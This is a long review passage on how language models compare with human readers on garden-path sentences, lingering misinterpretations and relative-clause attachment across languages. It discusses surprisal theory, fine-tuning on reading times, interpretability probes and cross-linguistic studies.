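After training on all three types, the model also ranked them in the same order of difficulty as humans do. It predicted reading times for three collections of ordinary text better than before, even though it had been trained only on garden-path sentences and their unambiguous versions. However, the training made it a somewhat worse language model. Its average surprisal on one collection of stories rose by about 0.6 bits per token, and its accuracy on a standard set of grammatical minimal pairs fell from 82% to 80%.

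Training the model on reduced relatives alone also raised its predicted slowdowns for the other types, from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for clause complements and from 18.1 to 48.9 for intransitive verbs. Yoshida and colleagues infer that the model had learned something general about garden paths. But it now predicted similar slowdowns for these two types, while the percentages in the table imply human slowdowns of about 50 milliseconds for clause complements and 120 for intransitive verbs. The model therefore predicted the whole delay for clause complements but less than half of it for intransitive verbs.

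### A test on object relative clauses

Success on garden paths would mean little if fine-tuning could make a model reproduce any delay, so the team tried the same method on a difficulty that most researchers do not attribute to prediction. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator". In the object relative clause (the first example), the reader has already seen the verb's subject and expects a verb, so surprisal theory predicts faster reading at "attacked". The usual explanation for the delay is that the reader has to connect "attacked" with "the reporter", which puts more load on memory when the two are further apart.

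Before fine-tuning, the models predicted faster reading at the verb, as expected. Afterwards they predicted a slowdown, but even the best, the largest of the three GPT-2 models, captured only 22% of the slowdown seen in human readers. In most cases fine-tuning also made the models worse at predicting ordinary reading times. Yoshida and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works for difficulties that come from prediction but struggles with others.

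The contrast is hard to interpret because the two cases required different changes to the model's predictions. Ordinary GPT-2 already predicts garden-path delays in the right direction, so training only had to enlarge them. For object relatives, training had to reverse the prediction, which may be harder to learn from 24 pairs of sentences.

It is also unclear where the difficulty arises. In the eye-tracking study, Timkey and colleagues found that readers of object relatives jumped back more than twice as often at "the" and at the noun that follows it, but slightly less often at the verb. In self-paced reading, some of the delay at the verb may therefore be spillover from the earlier words. Yoshida and colleagues deliberately left spillover out of this test, so their models' predicted delay did not include it.

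Surprisal predicts part of this earlier difficulty. When readers moved on without jumping back, object relatives slowed them by 17 milliseconds at "the", and GPT-2 predicted 14. But it underestimated how often they would jump back, as it did for garden paths. The largest increase in jumping back that any model predicted at the noun was 24%, compared with 154% in people.

### What the successful model proves

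Yoshida and colleagues call their result an existence proof. Earlier researchers knew they could test only a few of the possible language models, but they took the repeated failures as strong evidence that surprisal could not explain garden paths. A small change to a familiar model removes most of the underestimation, which weakens that argument.

It is not very surprising that such a model exists, because Ryan Cotterell proves in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* that, under mild conditions, a suitable language model exists for any pattern of difficulty. One can choose a difficulty for each possible next word and then give the word a probability that falls exponentially with that difficulty. Suppose only two words can come next, with difficulties of 1 and 3. Their weights are 2⁻¹ and 2⁻³, which become probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling to add up to 1.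 The surprisals are then 0.32 and 2.32 bits, which differ by 2, as the difficulties do.

Cotterell's proof lets the baseline reading time vary with the preceding words. Requiring a single fixed baseline would rule out very few models, even though garden-path experiments compare the same word after different beginnings. An experiment usually measures only one continuation of each beginning, so a theorist can give that word whatever probability its reading time requires and divide the remaining probability among words the experiment didn't test.

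Some probability distribution will therefore fit almost any result, and finding one does not show that readers have those expectations. The informative findings from Yoshida and colleagues are the ones the theorem doesn't guarantee. Their model predicted delays for verbs it had not seen in training, partly transferred to new constructions and improved on ordinary text. Fine-tuning had only limited success with object relatives, so it can't yet fit everything, though the researchers leave open whether more data would change this.

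They accept that surprisal theory may be unfalsifiable in practice if any training procedure is allowed, and they propose two ways to prevent this. One is to require that the probabilities come from natural text, perhaps in an amount that a person could plausibly read and hear, because Hale's original theory held that frequency affects performance. A strict version of this rule would exclude the team's own fine-tuned model and bring the original gap back.

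The other remedy is to require that the structures and their probabilities be real mental states, which researchers could look for in the brain. This would put surprisal theory in conflict with reanalysis, because a reader who already has both structures in mind doesn't need to build a new one when "remained" arrives. If the structures and probabilities don't have to be real mental states, the two theories can coexist, since surprisal might describe the size of the difficulty and reanalysis the process that produces it.

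Cotterell is more critical of fine-tuning on reading times and regards it as a symptom of the problem. For about two decades, researchers avoided the tautology by assuming that a reader's expectations match the statistics of written text. This assumption predicts that better models of text should be better models of reading, and inverse scaling contradicts that prediction. Cotterell wants researchers to choose the model on grounds independent of reading times, such as memory limits measured in other tasks.

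Another option is to train models only on the kind and amount of language that a child receives. Cotterell objects that with so little text, the design of the network largely determines the result, and that what children hear may not determine how adults read.

### The case for reanalysis

Researchers who favour reanalysis can reply with the eye-tracking data, where the models succeed when readers move straight on but fail when readers jump back. Timkey and colleagues take the models' success in the first case as evidence that their expectations are already close to human ones.

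Any attempt to close the gap by raising surprisal faces a problem. In the eye-tracking data, a bit of surprisal adds roughly as much time when readers move on as when they reread. If a model's surprisal were high enough to predict the hundreds of milliseconds spent rereading, it would also predict a delay of that order for readers who move straight on. Those readers slow down by less than 20 milliseconds. Yoshida and colleagues trained and tested their model on self-paced reading, which combines the two cases in a single time, so their result does not resolve this problem.

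The required surprisals also look implausibly high. The lower end of Timkey and colleagues' estimate for the rereading delay at the word after the critical one was 419 milliseconds. Even at the most generous conversion rate from their regressions, 12.4 milliseconds per bit, predicting that delay would take about 34 more bits of surprisal in the ambiguous version than in the unambiguous one. The model with that rate gave no word in any of the test sentences more than 25 bits.

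For these models, the gap can't be explained by very surprising words taking disproportionately long to read. The team compared garden-path words with equally surprising words in ordinary sentences. For words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, readers who jumped back took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past the next word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in ambiguous garden paths. No formula that converts surprisal into reading time, linear or curved, can give both averages for the same surprisal. Changing the formula therefore can't close the gap, though a different set of probabilities might.

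A defender of surprisal could reply that readers' expectations differ. A reader who has dropped the correct parse might be extremely surprised and jump back, while another who has kept it moves on. An average probability for each word would hide this difference. Timkey and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which readers jump back because none of the parses they have kept fits the new word. But these readers would then have to construct a new parse, which is what reanalysis means.

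The eye-tracking results therefore favour an account in which surprisal explains ordinary reading and a separate process handles failed parses. That account does not yet predict the size of the delays. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen say it would need a measure of ordinary processing difficulty, a signal that the current parse has failed, and a measure of how difficult the repair is. A language model could supply the first two, with a sudden rise in surprisal as the signal. Arehalli and colleagues had already noted that it is often unclear how to calculate the difficulty of repair from existing theories. If researchers estimated it from the garden-path delays themselves, the reanalysis account would be open to the same criticism, that it could fit any result.

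## Do models hold on to the wrong reading, as people do?

People often keep part of the wrong reading of a garden-path sentence even after they understand its main clause, which psychologists call a lingering misinterpretation. In 2001, Kiel Christianson and colleagues asked people questions after sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Nearly 90% agreed that the deer had run, but about 60% also said that the man had hunted the deer, although "hunted" has no object in the finished sentence. This error was much less common when a comma followed "hunted". In 2009, Nikole Patson and colleagues found the same error without leading questions, by asking people to paraphrase such sentences. Many wrote something like "The boy washed the dog and the dog barked".

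Answering "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" isn't strictly a mistake. A man is hunting and a deer runs off, so he may well have been hunting that deer, though the sentence doesn't state it. Verbs like "wash" make a clearer test, because "the boy washed" with no object means that he washed himself. After "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", it is therefore wrong to answer "yes" to "Did the boy wash the dog?"

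### The same questions put to models

Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, gave 24 of Christianson's sentences to GPT-2, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 and two models of other designs. They fed in each sentence in five pieces and asked the question after every piece. All four models still favoured the wrong reading after "ran", the word that rules it out. With the comma, only LLaMA-2 switched to the right answer, and its accuracy was close to people's with and without the comma.

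Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) ran a much larger study, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, that separated the possible causes. They compared each garden path with a reordered version that doesn't mislead readers, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". In 45 sets of sentences, they also varied whether the noun was a plausible object of the verb ("hunted the deer") or an implausible one ("hunted the child"). Another 24 sets used verbs like "wash" and "drop", which have a complete meaning without an object. Each participant read one test sentence, shown word by word, and had five seconds to answer one question.

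The researchers gave the models the same questions, after a few solved examples without garden paths. The table shows the percentage of correct answers ("no") for people and the average probability of the correct answer for three of the models.

| Sentence | Version | People | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible object ("hunted the deer") | Garden path | 13 | 15 | 9 | 68 |
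| | Reordered | 20 | 22 | 16 | 44 |
| Implausible object ("hunted the child") | Garden path | 48 | 36 | 62 | 89 |
| | Reordered | 56 | 55 | 83 | 92 |
| Verb like "wash" ("washed the dog") | Garden path | 30 | 20 | 22 | 92 |
| | Reordered | 64 | 46 | 83 | 99 |

Four out of five people said that the man hunted the deer even after reading the reordered sentence, which had no wrong structure to hold on to. The garden path lowered accuracy by only another 6.5 points, and this difference just missed statistical significance. Most of the "yes" answers for verbs like "hunt" therefore come from ordinary inference about hunters and deer. An implausible object raised accuracy by about 35 points, far more than reordering did. For verbs like "wash", the garden path lowered accuracy by 33 points, the study's best evidence that people hold on to a wrong structure.

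People in this experiment also did much worse than Christianson's participants, who answered 56% of such questions correctly in one version of the task. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that those participants got used to the construction over many trials. The time limit may also have contributed to the gap, since the researchers counted a missing answer as wrong.

Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4 followed the human pattern on all three comparisons. How often a verb takes an object in Wikipedia hardly predicted people's answers, so the type of verb mattered more. Across the five families of models, the larger ones matched people more closely on which individual sentences were hardest, while instruction tuning made little difference. The strongest model, o1-preview, averaged 78%, but for plausible objects it did better after the garden path than after the easy version. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model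 did the same, but people did not.

Paraphrasing gave similar results. Most models split the reordered sentences correctly (for example, "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods.") more than 90% of the time, but did worse on the garden-path sentences. The researchers also asked the image generator DALL-E 3 to draw the sentences. For verbs like "wash", 75% of its pictures of garden-path sentences included the wrong event, such as a boy washing a dog, compared with 21% for the reordered versions.

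### Larger models and models that reason first

The same team extended the test to 31 models and four types of garden path in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025). They also included three structures that are hard for other reasons, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". OpenAI's GPT-5, set to reason only briefly before answering, got 94% right on these three structures and 47% on the garden paths. People got 32% right on the three structures and 26% on the garden paths.

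The next table breaks down the garden-path results. The last column shows how many points GPT-5 gained when the researchers let it reason at length.

| Garden path | People | GPT-5, brief reasoning | Same, easy version | Gain from long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | 13 | 32 | 27 | +55 |
| The complex houses married soldiers | 19 | 45 | 80 | +36 |
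| The policeman saw the lights were off | 30 | 45 | 53 | +47 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime | 42 | 65 | 98 | +29 |

Two rows give clear evidence of a garden-path effect. GPT-5 had no trouble with the sentence about the chef when it included "which was hired", and nearly always handled the one about the complex that housed married soldiers when the verb was in the past tense. On the hunting sentence it scored slightly lower on the easy version, so its errors there again came mostly from inference. The policeman question is similarly doubtful, because the expected answer to "Did the policeman see the lights?" is "no", but someone who sees that the lights are off has arguably seen the lights.

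Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that the other structures strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while garden paths require a reader to discard an interpretation. GPT-5's large gains show that a strong model can do this when it can reason first. But Qwen-0.6B, the smallest model tested, lost between 28 and 51 points on the garden paths when it reasoned first.

Accuracy did not rise steadily with model size, but the order of difficulty did become more like people's. The closest match was o4-mini, which ranked the seven structures almost as people did (a rank correlation of 0.93). Whether a model did worse on the hard version than on the easy one, as people do, depended on its strength, because very weak models failed both versions and very strong ones passed both. The team tested no commercial models from Anthropic or Google.

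### Are both readings present inside the model?

We can't tell from a model's answer to a question whether it ever had the wrong structure. Li and colleagues looked inside GPT-2 with a probe trained to recover a sentence's syntactic tree. By the end of the sentence, the tree had changed to the correct structure for only 17% of the garden paths, and for 50% of those with a comma. But a probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

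Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b, using sparse autoencoders. These are extra networks trained to re-express a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Hanna and Mueller looked for the features that most affected whether the model continued "After the politician signed the bill" with a comma, which fits the object reading, or with "was", which fits the correct one.

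Many of the influential features in the later layers were syntactic. One was active at words where a subordinate clause could end, others at objects or subjects. To test whether Pythia used them, the researchers switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and adjusted the features that mark the end of a clause. The model's preference reversed, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. On ambiguous beginnings, features for both readings were active, so the model represents both possibilities and gives one more weight. This explanation is incomplete, because the features the team examined reproduced the models' overall preferences poorly, and some had no interpretable meaning.

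They then asked the models comprehension questions. Pythia gave the same answer to every question, but Gemma answered 71% correctly after intransitive-verb garden paths and 83% after clause-complement ones. The features Gemma used to answer barely overlapped with the syntactic features found earlier (0.2% for one sentence type and zero for the other), and switching those syntactic features on or off hardly changed the answers. Many of the features behind the answers favoured "yes" and were active on phrases like "Of course". A wrong answer from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it has kept the wrong structure.

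### Does the abandoned reading affect what comes next?

Researchers can avoid questions altogether by looking at what people write or say after a garden path. In 2006, Roger van Gompel and colleagues had participants read a sentence like the one about the deer and then complete a fragment such as "While the nurse washed…". Participants added an object ("washed the baby") in 33.6% of completions after the garden path and 29.1% after the version with a comma. People tend to reuse structures they have just come across, so the difference suggests that the object reading was still active after the sentence had ruled it out.

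Xiang Ding ran a version of this experiment on 24 open models, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026). A transformer computes its internal state for each word when it reads that word, and later words can't change that state. The model therefore computes the state of "the deer" before it reads "ran", while the deer still looks like the object. When it processes later text, the model could use that state or the states of "ran into the woods", which can reflect the correction.

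Each test item is a first sentence (the prime) followed by a target about different people and events. These are the main primes:

| Prime | Example |
|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. |
| Comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. |
| Real object | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. |
| No possible object | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. |
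| No possible object, comma | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

Ding measured the preference for an object in the target by comparing two strings with the same words:

L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby,) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby)

To separate the wrong reading from the missing comma, Ding used the crossed design described earlier, here applied to primes:

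A = (L after garden path − L after "slept") − (L after comma − L after "slept,")

The two primes within each bracket have the same punctuation, and both brackets compare the same two verbs. The part of the effect that remains needs both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object. These are the conditions under which a reader builds the object reading and then has to abandon it.

Across the 22 models in the main experiment, A averaged 0.72 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), which roughly doubles the odds that the model treats "the baby" as an object. When the prime contained a real object, the same calculation gave about 0.95 nats, so the abandoned reading had about three quarters of the effect of a real object. A was positive in all 22 models, and the effect appeared again on 48 new sets of sentences and on Christianson's original items. In 11 of 12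 models, it also appeared in freely sampled completions, where it raised the share of completions with an object by 5 percentage points on average.

Two further primes tested simpler explanations. A model might learn from the garden path only that this writer leaves out commas. "While the man hunted they ran into the woods" also lacks the comma, but "they" can't be an object. Compared with this prime, the garden path still had an effect of 0.47 nats, so the missing comma explains at most a third of the result. The string "hunted the deer" might also have an effect even if the model doesn't analyze the whole sentence. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the same string, but "the deer" can't be an object, and the effect was typically 12% as large. In Llama-3.1-70B it was 45%, so word sequences alone seem to matter more in some strong models.

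For clause-complement garden paths, the effect on the same targets was only 0.03 nats, though it was positive in 19 of the 22 models. The targets differed in structure from the primes, and even a real object in such a prime had little influence on them.

### A second effect in the opposite direction

A garden path is also evidence that the text contains clauses that end without a comma, so a model that adapts to it should show lower surprisal at the next garden path. Ding measured this with the surprisal of "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried". If the object reading persists, it should raise the surprisal because the model treats "the baby" as an object, while adaptation should lower it. The contrast averaged only 0.05 nats, and its sign varied between models, as one would expect if the two effects nearly cancelled.

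The persistence of the object reading and adaptation to the correct structure depend on different properties of the prime. In all 22 models, the object reading persisted more when the model had more strongly predicted an object after "hunted". In 21 of them, the model adapted more to the correct structure when "ran" was more surprising. To test the second relation directly, Ding changed only the ending of each prime. This kept the object reading equally strong but varied how surprising its rejection was. More surprising endings led to more adaptation in the three models where the earlier analysis had found the relation, and made no difference in the two where it had not.

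The two effects also come from different words. To find out which, Ding used activation patching, which replaces parts of the network's internal activity with activity from another sentence. In one test, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" in the garden path with those from the comma version, where the deer is already a subject. The target then used the substituted states, and everything else stayed the same. In another test, Ding replaced the states of "ran into the woods" with states recomputed as if the model had read the deer as a subject.

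Across nine models, changing the states of "the deer" left 37% of the object effect on average, and almost none in the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Changing the states of the main clause left all of the effect on average, and nearly doubled it in those two models. Changing the main clause also made the next garden path more surprising in every model, which fits the idea that adaptation depends on the main clause's states. When Ding replaced the states of "the deer" with others in which it was also an object, between 70% and 111% of the effect remained in the seven models tested. The loss in the first test therefore came from removing the object reading, not from the substitution itself.

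Something similar happens with corrected facts. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", eight of nine models still gave Thursday more probability than when the first sentence was about a dinner. But in six of the nine models, Thursday influenced the answer only through the words that came after the first statement, unlike in garden paths.

### Why the human comparison reverses

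Van Gompel's comparison of garden-path sentences with versions that have a comma doesn't work on models without changes. When Ding applied it to the sampled completions, only 4 of 12 models reliably produced more objects after the garden path, and 7 of the 8 Llama and Qwen models reliably produced fewer. In Llama-3.1-70B, the share of completions with an object was 17.6 percentage points lower after the garden path.

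The cause is that models also copy the style of the prime. After a garden path, up to 29% of their completions were new garden paths, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried", compared with at most 2.4% after a prime with a comma. "Washed" has no object in these sentences, so they count against the object reading. People had completed the fragments aloud, so they had no commas to copy. When Ding left out such completions, the difference was positive in all 12 models, but this is partly because the exclusion removes completions without objects mainly from the garden-path condition. The crossed design is better evidence, since its "slept" primes also lack the comma and it counts every completion. For the same reason, the models' 5 points and the human 4.5 points do not measure the same thing.

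The models in Ding's study also gave answers to Christianson's questions that fit the wrong reading. They answered that the man hunted the deer much more often after the garden-path sentence than after the version with a comma, and more often still when the misleading stretch was longer, as people do. But the sentences that produced the most wrong answers were not the ones that most raised the probability of objects in later text. In the ten models that could answer the control questions, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.30 to 0.15, although each measure was internally consistent.

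## Do models attach relative clauses to the same noun as speakers do?

The sentence "Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephew of the teacher that was divorced" has two possible structures. The relative clause "that was divorced" may describe the nephew, which is called high attachment, or the teacher, which is called low attachment. ("Nephew" heads the whole phrase "the nephew of the teacher", so it is higher in the sentence's tree.) Both readings remain possible after the last word, so neither is a mistake, unlike in a garden-path sentence, where only one structure fits the whole sentence. People still tend to prefer one reading.

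A model can't learn this preference just by learning what is grammatical, because grammar allows both readings. The preference also seems to vary between languages. English speakers tend to attach the clause to the low noun, while in the best-known experiments Spanish speakers reading translations of the same sentences attached it to the high noun. In English the low noun is also the nearest one, so a network that attaches every clause to the latest noun will match English speakers by accident. Testing the network in Spanish could reveal this.

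### How speakers choose

Under Lyn Frazier's principle of late closure, readers add new words to the phrase they are currently reading. This should save effort in any language, so psychologists once expected all speakers to attach relative clauses low, to the nearer noun. Cuetos and Mitchell (1988), in *Cross-linguistic differences in parsing*, tested the principle with sentences like "The journalist interviewed the daughter of the colonel who had had the accident". English speakers mostly thought the colonel had had the accident, while Spanish speakers mostly thought the daughter had. In self-paced reading, Spanish speakers also slowed down at a later phrase if it showed that the clause described the colonel.

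Aguilar and Grillo explain in *Spanish is not different* (2021) why the result was a problem for theories of how children learn a language. If children need parsing preferences to work out a language's grammar, they can't first learn those preferences from the same language.

Eva Fernández confirmed the difference in 2003 with 24 sentences in each language, using both reading times and questions. However, Manuel Carreiras and Charles Clifton found high attachment in Spanish but no preference in American English (the 1988 participants were British). The benchmark of 2,000 readers found only a small delay for high attachment in English.

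Gibson, Pearlmutter and colleagues (1996), in *Recency preference in the human sentence processing mechanism*, showed that Spanish speakers favour the nearest noun under some conditions. They gave 24 Spanish speakers phrases with three candidate nouns, such as "the lamp near the painting of the house that was damaged in the flood", and used singular and plural forms so that only one noun agreed with the verb. Readers rejected the phrase least often when the clause described the last noun, more often when it described the first, and most often when it described the middle one. If readers had only preferred high attachment, they would have rejected the first noun least often. Gibson and colleagues concluded that Spanish speakers also prefer to attach clauses to recent words, but that this preference exists alongside one for the noun closest to the main verb, which can be stronger when there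 are only two nouns.

The length of the clause and its place in the sentence also matter. In *Relative clause attachment in German, English, Spanish and French*, Hemforth, Fernandez and colleagues (2015) compared short clauses ("the son of the colonel who died") with long ones ("who tragically died of a stroke"). Long clauses led to more high attachment in German, English and Spanish, possibly because readers silently pause before a long clause, which separates it from the nearest noun. People also attached high more often when the two nouns were the object of the sentence ("The doctor met the son of the colonel who died") than when they were its subject or topic. The effect was larger in German and Spanish than in English. French readers attached high more often overall, wherever the nouns stood.

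### Is Spanish a high-attachment language?

In the 2015 questionnaires of Hemforth and colleagues, Spanish speakers chose low attachment more often than high in both positions. This contradicts the well-known finding from older studies that Spanish speakers prefer high attachment. Whether researchers expect a human-like model to attach high or low in Spanish therefore depends on which studies they rely on.

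One explanation is that some of the older sentences had a third structure. In "Juan vio al hijo del médico que corría", "que corría" can be a relative clause, "that was running", about the son or the doctor. The sentence can also mean "Juan saw the doctor's son running", and then only the son can be the runner. Linguists call this third structure a pseudo-relative. Spanish, Italian and French have it, but English does not and uses "running" without "that" instead. Nino Grillo and João Costa proposed that readers choose the pseudo-relative where they can because it is simpler, and that experimenters then count the result as high attachment.

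The pseudo-relative mainly follows verbs of perception such as "see" and "hear", so the proposal predicts more high attachment after these verbs than after others. Grillo and Costa found that Italians attached high after such verbs and low after verbs like "know". In two Spanish questionnaires, Aguilar and Grillo also found more high attachment when a pseudo-relative was possible. Pozniak, Hemforth and colleagues extended the work to French with questionnaires and eye tracking. On this account, Spanish and English speakers share a preference for low attachment, and the languages differ only in their grammar.

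The pseudo-relative account probably doesn't explain everything. The journalist in the 1988 example interviews the daughter, and in the Spanish version of the Andrew sentence he has dinner with the nephew, and neither verb is a perception verb. If many of the original sentences were like these, the pseudo-relative can't explain why Spanish speakers attached the relative clauses high. Goad, Guzzo and White, in *Parsing Ambiguous Relative Clauses in L2 English*, still describe English as having a weak preference for low attachment and Spanish as having a stronger preference for high attachment.

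A model can therefore be human-like only for particular sentences. The safest comparison is to give models and people the same sentences and check whether a longer clause or a different verb shifts the model's choices in the same direction as people's.

### What recurrent networks learned from Wikipedia

Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment*, ran the first detailed test of language models, using Fernández's sentences and recurrent networks (LSTMs). To draw conclusions about this type of network, they used five English models that differed only in their random starting point, and five Spanish ones. All ten learned from Wikipedia, the Spanish models from about 80 million words.

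To find out which noun a model links to the clause, Davis and van Schijndel made one noun singular and the other plural, so that the verb of the relative clause could agree with only one of them:

- "Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephew of the teachers that was divorced" (high)
- "Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephews of the teacher that was divorced" (low)

The measure is the difference in surprisal at "was":

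bias = S(was | … the nephew of the teachers that) − S(was | … the nephews of the teacher that)

A positive number means "was" is easier for the model when it agrees with the low noun. The researchers also built a much larger set by putting every pair of 40 common nouns into 40 sentence frames, which gave 249,600 sentences. Many make little sense ("Everybody ignored the system of the buildings that was"), but they show whether a result depends on a few particular nouns.

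In English the bias was 0.77, a reliable preference for low attachment and apparently a human one. The next experiment used sentences in which the low noun was out of reach:

- "Everybody ignored the boy that the girls hated that was boring"
- "Everybody ignored the boys that the girl hated that was boring"

The last clause can't describe the girl or girls, who are inside another relative clause, so "was" is grammatical only in the sentence with one boy. The models still preferred the verb to agree with the nearer noun, and this bias (1.15) was larger than in the sentences where low attachment is allowed.

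This weakens the first English result considerably. A network that expects "was" after any recent singular noun would produce both numbers without attaching the clause to anything. A nearby noun can also mislead people about a verb, but Davis and van Schijndel estimated from experiments on similar agreement errors that people would mostly choose the right noun here.

In Spanish, the models showed no reliable preference on Fernández's sentences, although her participants had preferred high attachment. On the larger set, the models had a small bias of 0.21 toward low attachment. They therefore learned the low-attachment preference of English speakers but not the high-attachment preference of Spanish speakers.

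### Could the networks have learned high attachment?

A network that always favours recent words might be unable to learn high attachment from any data. To test this, Davis and van Schijndel invented a small language with 30 nouns, 14 verbs and English-like rules, and trained networks on 120,000 of its sentences. When every relative clause in the training data attached high, 20 sentences with relative clauses were enough for the networks to prefer high attachment in new sentences.

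They then put relative clauses in a tenth of the training sentences and varied the share that attached high. The networks preferred low attachment in every test sentence when that share was 0 to 40%, and high attachment in every one when it was 50% or more. A network with a strong bias towards recent words should still have preferred low attachment at an even split, so the bias must be weak.

The Spanish training text probably caused the failure. Among relative clauses whose attachment was clear, about 37% attached high in Spanish Wikipedia and about 45% in a collection of Spanish newspaper text. The Wikipedia figure is below the 40% at which the networks in the artificial language still preferred low attachment. The Spanish networks therefore behaved roughly as the frequencies in their text would predict.

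### Do readers' preferences show up in text?

Davis and van Schijndel concluded from this that training on text may not be enough to give a model human attachment preferences, because text records production (what writers chose to write), while these preferences belong to comprehension (how readers interpret a clause that could modify either noun). They cite work by Andrew Kehler and Hannah Rohde suggesting that grammar and the topic of the passage guide speakers, while listeners also rely on pragmatic clues, such as how one statement relates to the next. If so, text contains only some of the information a model needs. In its strongest form, the argument implies that no amount of raw text will make a model interpret such sentences as people do.

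This also matters for surprisal theory. In a 1988 study, Spanish readers slowed down at words that forced low attachment, but a model that had learned the frequencies in Spanish Wikipedia would predict slowing at words that forced high attachment.

The argument assumes that Spanish readers prefer high attachment, which is disputed. If they attach true relative clauses low, as Aguilar and Grillo argue, then readers and writers share the same preference, and the networks' bias toward low attachment is less of a failure. The best evidence against this objection comes from Fernández's participants, who attached high in the sentences on which the networks had no preference.

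The counts are also coarse, because they combine all relative clauses with a clear attachment, while the test sentences use nouns like "nephew" and "teacher". Earlier studies found that the kind of noun and preposition changes people's choices in both Spanish and English. A reader who had learned separate frequencies for different kinds of noun might well expect high attachment after "the nephew of the teacher", even if low attachment is more common overall. Davis and van Schijndel mention the related possibility that people pool what they learn about several constructions into one general preference. But that would be unlikely to produce high attachment in Spanish, because Spanish speakers prefer low attachment for other phrases, such as prepositional ones.

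Some information about attachment is missing from text. Goad and colleagues played recorded English sentences to participants and varied where the speaker paused. Both the position of the pause and the length of the clause affected which noun people chose. Writing doesn't mark most pauses. Readers may supply them silently, as the effect of clause length suggests, but a model trained on text can learn about them only indirectly.

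The strongest form of the argument predicts that models trained mainly on text will not learn to attach high where writers more often attach low, but some later models do attach high in Spanish.

### A follow-up in Italian

*Investigating Syntactic Biases in Multilingual Transformers* (Kamerath and De Santo, 2025) is the most direct successor to the 2020 study and also measured surprisal at a verb that agrees with only one noun. It used Italian sentences designed to test the pseudo-relative. One example is "Maria heard the grandmother of the girls who was screaming insults", paired with the same sentence with "worked with" in place of "heard". Italians attach the relative clause high (to "grandmother") after "heard" and low (to "girls") after "worked with". Kamerath and De Santo tested two Italian models and three multilingual ones on 24 sets of four sentences.

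None of the five models reliably preferred either noun, and the verb made no reliable difference. In English, the three multilingual models differed. XLM-RoBERTa strongly preferred high attachment, multilingual BERT preferred low attachment in one of two experiments, and XLM had no preference.

These results are weaker evidence about language models than they seem. Four of the five models learned to fill in blanks in complete sentences, and only GePpeTto, a small Italian model, learned to predict each word from the words before it. Davis and van Schijndel had left out BERT for this reason, and the surprisals suggest that they were right to. In the first English experiment, the three multilingual models gave "was" and "were" an average surprisal of roughly 20 to 28. Even if the unit is bits, a surprisal of 20 means a probability of about one in a million for one of the most common words in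 English in a place where it fits perfectly, so we can learn little about attachment from these surprisals.

### Chatbots in six languages

Researchers can also ask a model directly which noun the clause describes, though prompting has general drawbacks. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tests five models on the 32 sets of sentences from the 2015 questionnaires. GPT-4o also translated the sentences into Japanese and Korean, and native speakers corrected the translations. The prompt told the model to identify the relative clause and then the person it modifies. Lee and colleagues discarded answers that identified the wrong clause or named neither noun.

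The table gives the percentage of high-attachment answers. The row for speakers follows the researchers' classification, which is based on the 2015 study for the four European languages and on earlier work for the other two.

| | English | Spanish | French | German | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | low | low | high | high | high | high |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 48 | 54 | 65 | 55 | 1 |
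| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23 | 88 | 81 | 93 | 52 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28 | 81 | 79 | 69 | 33 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 22 | 27 | 27 | 70 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 39 | 44 | 46 | 60 | 0 |
| Answers discarded | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 58 | 54 |

All five models preferred low attachment in English, and all five chose high attachment more often in Spanish, French and German. Gemini and GPT-3.5 chose it more than 80% of the time in Spanish. Learning from an enormous amount of text therefore does not force a model into low attachment in every language. But the result can't settle the argument about production and comprehension, because developers had also trained the models on human judgements of their answers, which are a kind of comprehension data. Testing a base model on the same Spanish sentences would be a cleaner test.

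The researchers counted Gemini and GPT-3.5 as wrong on Spanish because both models favored high attachment, while the people who read these sentences in 2015 mostly attached low. Judged against the 1988 finding that Spanish speakers prefer high attachment, those two models would match Spanish speakers best, and GPT-4o's preference would look more like that of English speakers. The German entry in the table also omits that German speakers in 2015 chose high attachment more often than low only when the nouns were the object of the sentence.

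The models responded somewhat to the factors that affect people's attachment choices. Across languages, they attached longer relative clauses high slightly more often, and in Spanish, French and German most models attached high more often in object position. But the statistical analysis pooled the five models within each language, so it can't show which of them share the human pattern.

In Korean, the models gave high-attachment answers 0 to 13% of the time, although earlier studies had found that Korean speakers attach high. In Japanese, which has a similar grammar, most of the models attached high. Both languages put the relative clause before the two nouns, but the low noun is still the nearest one ("[who drank] actor's relative").

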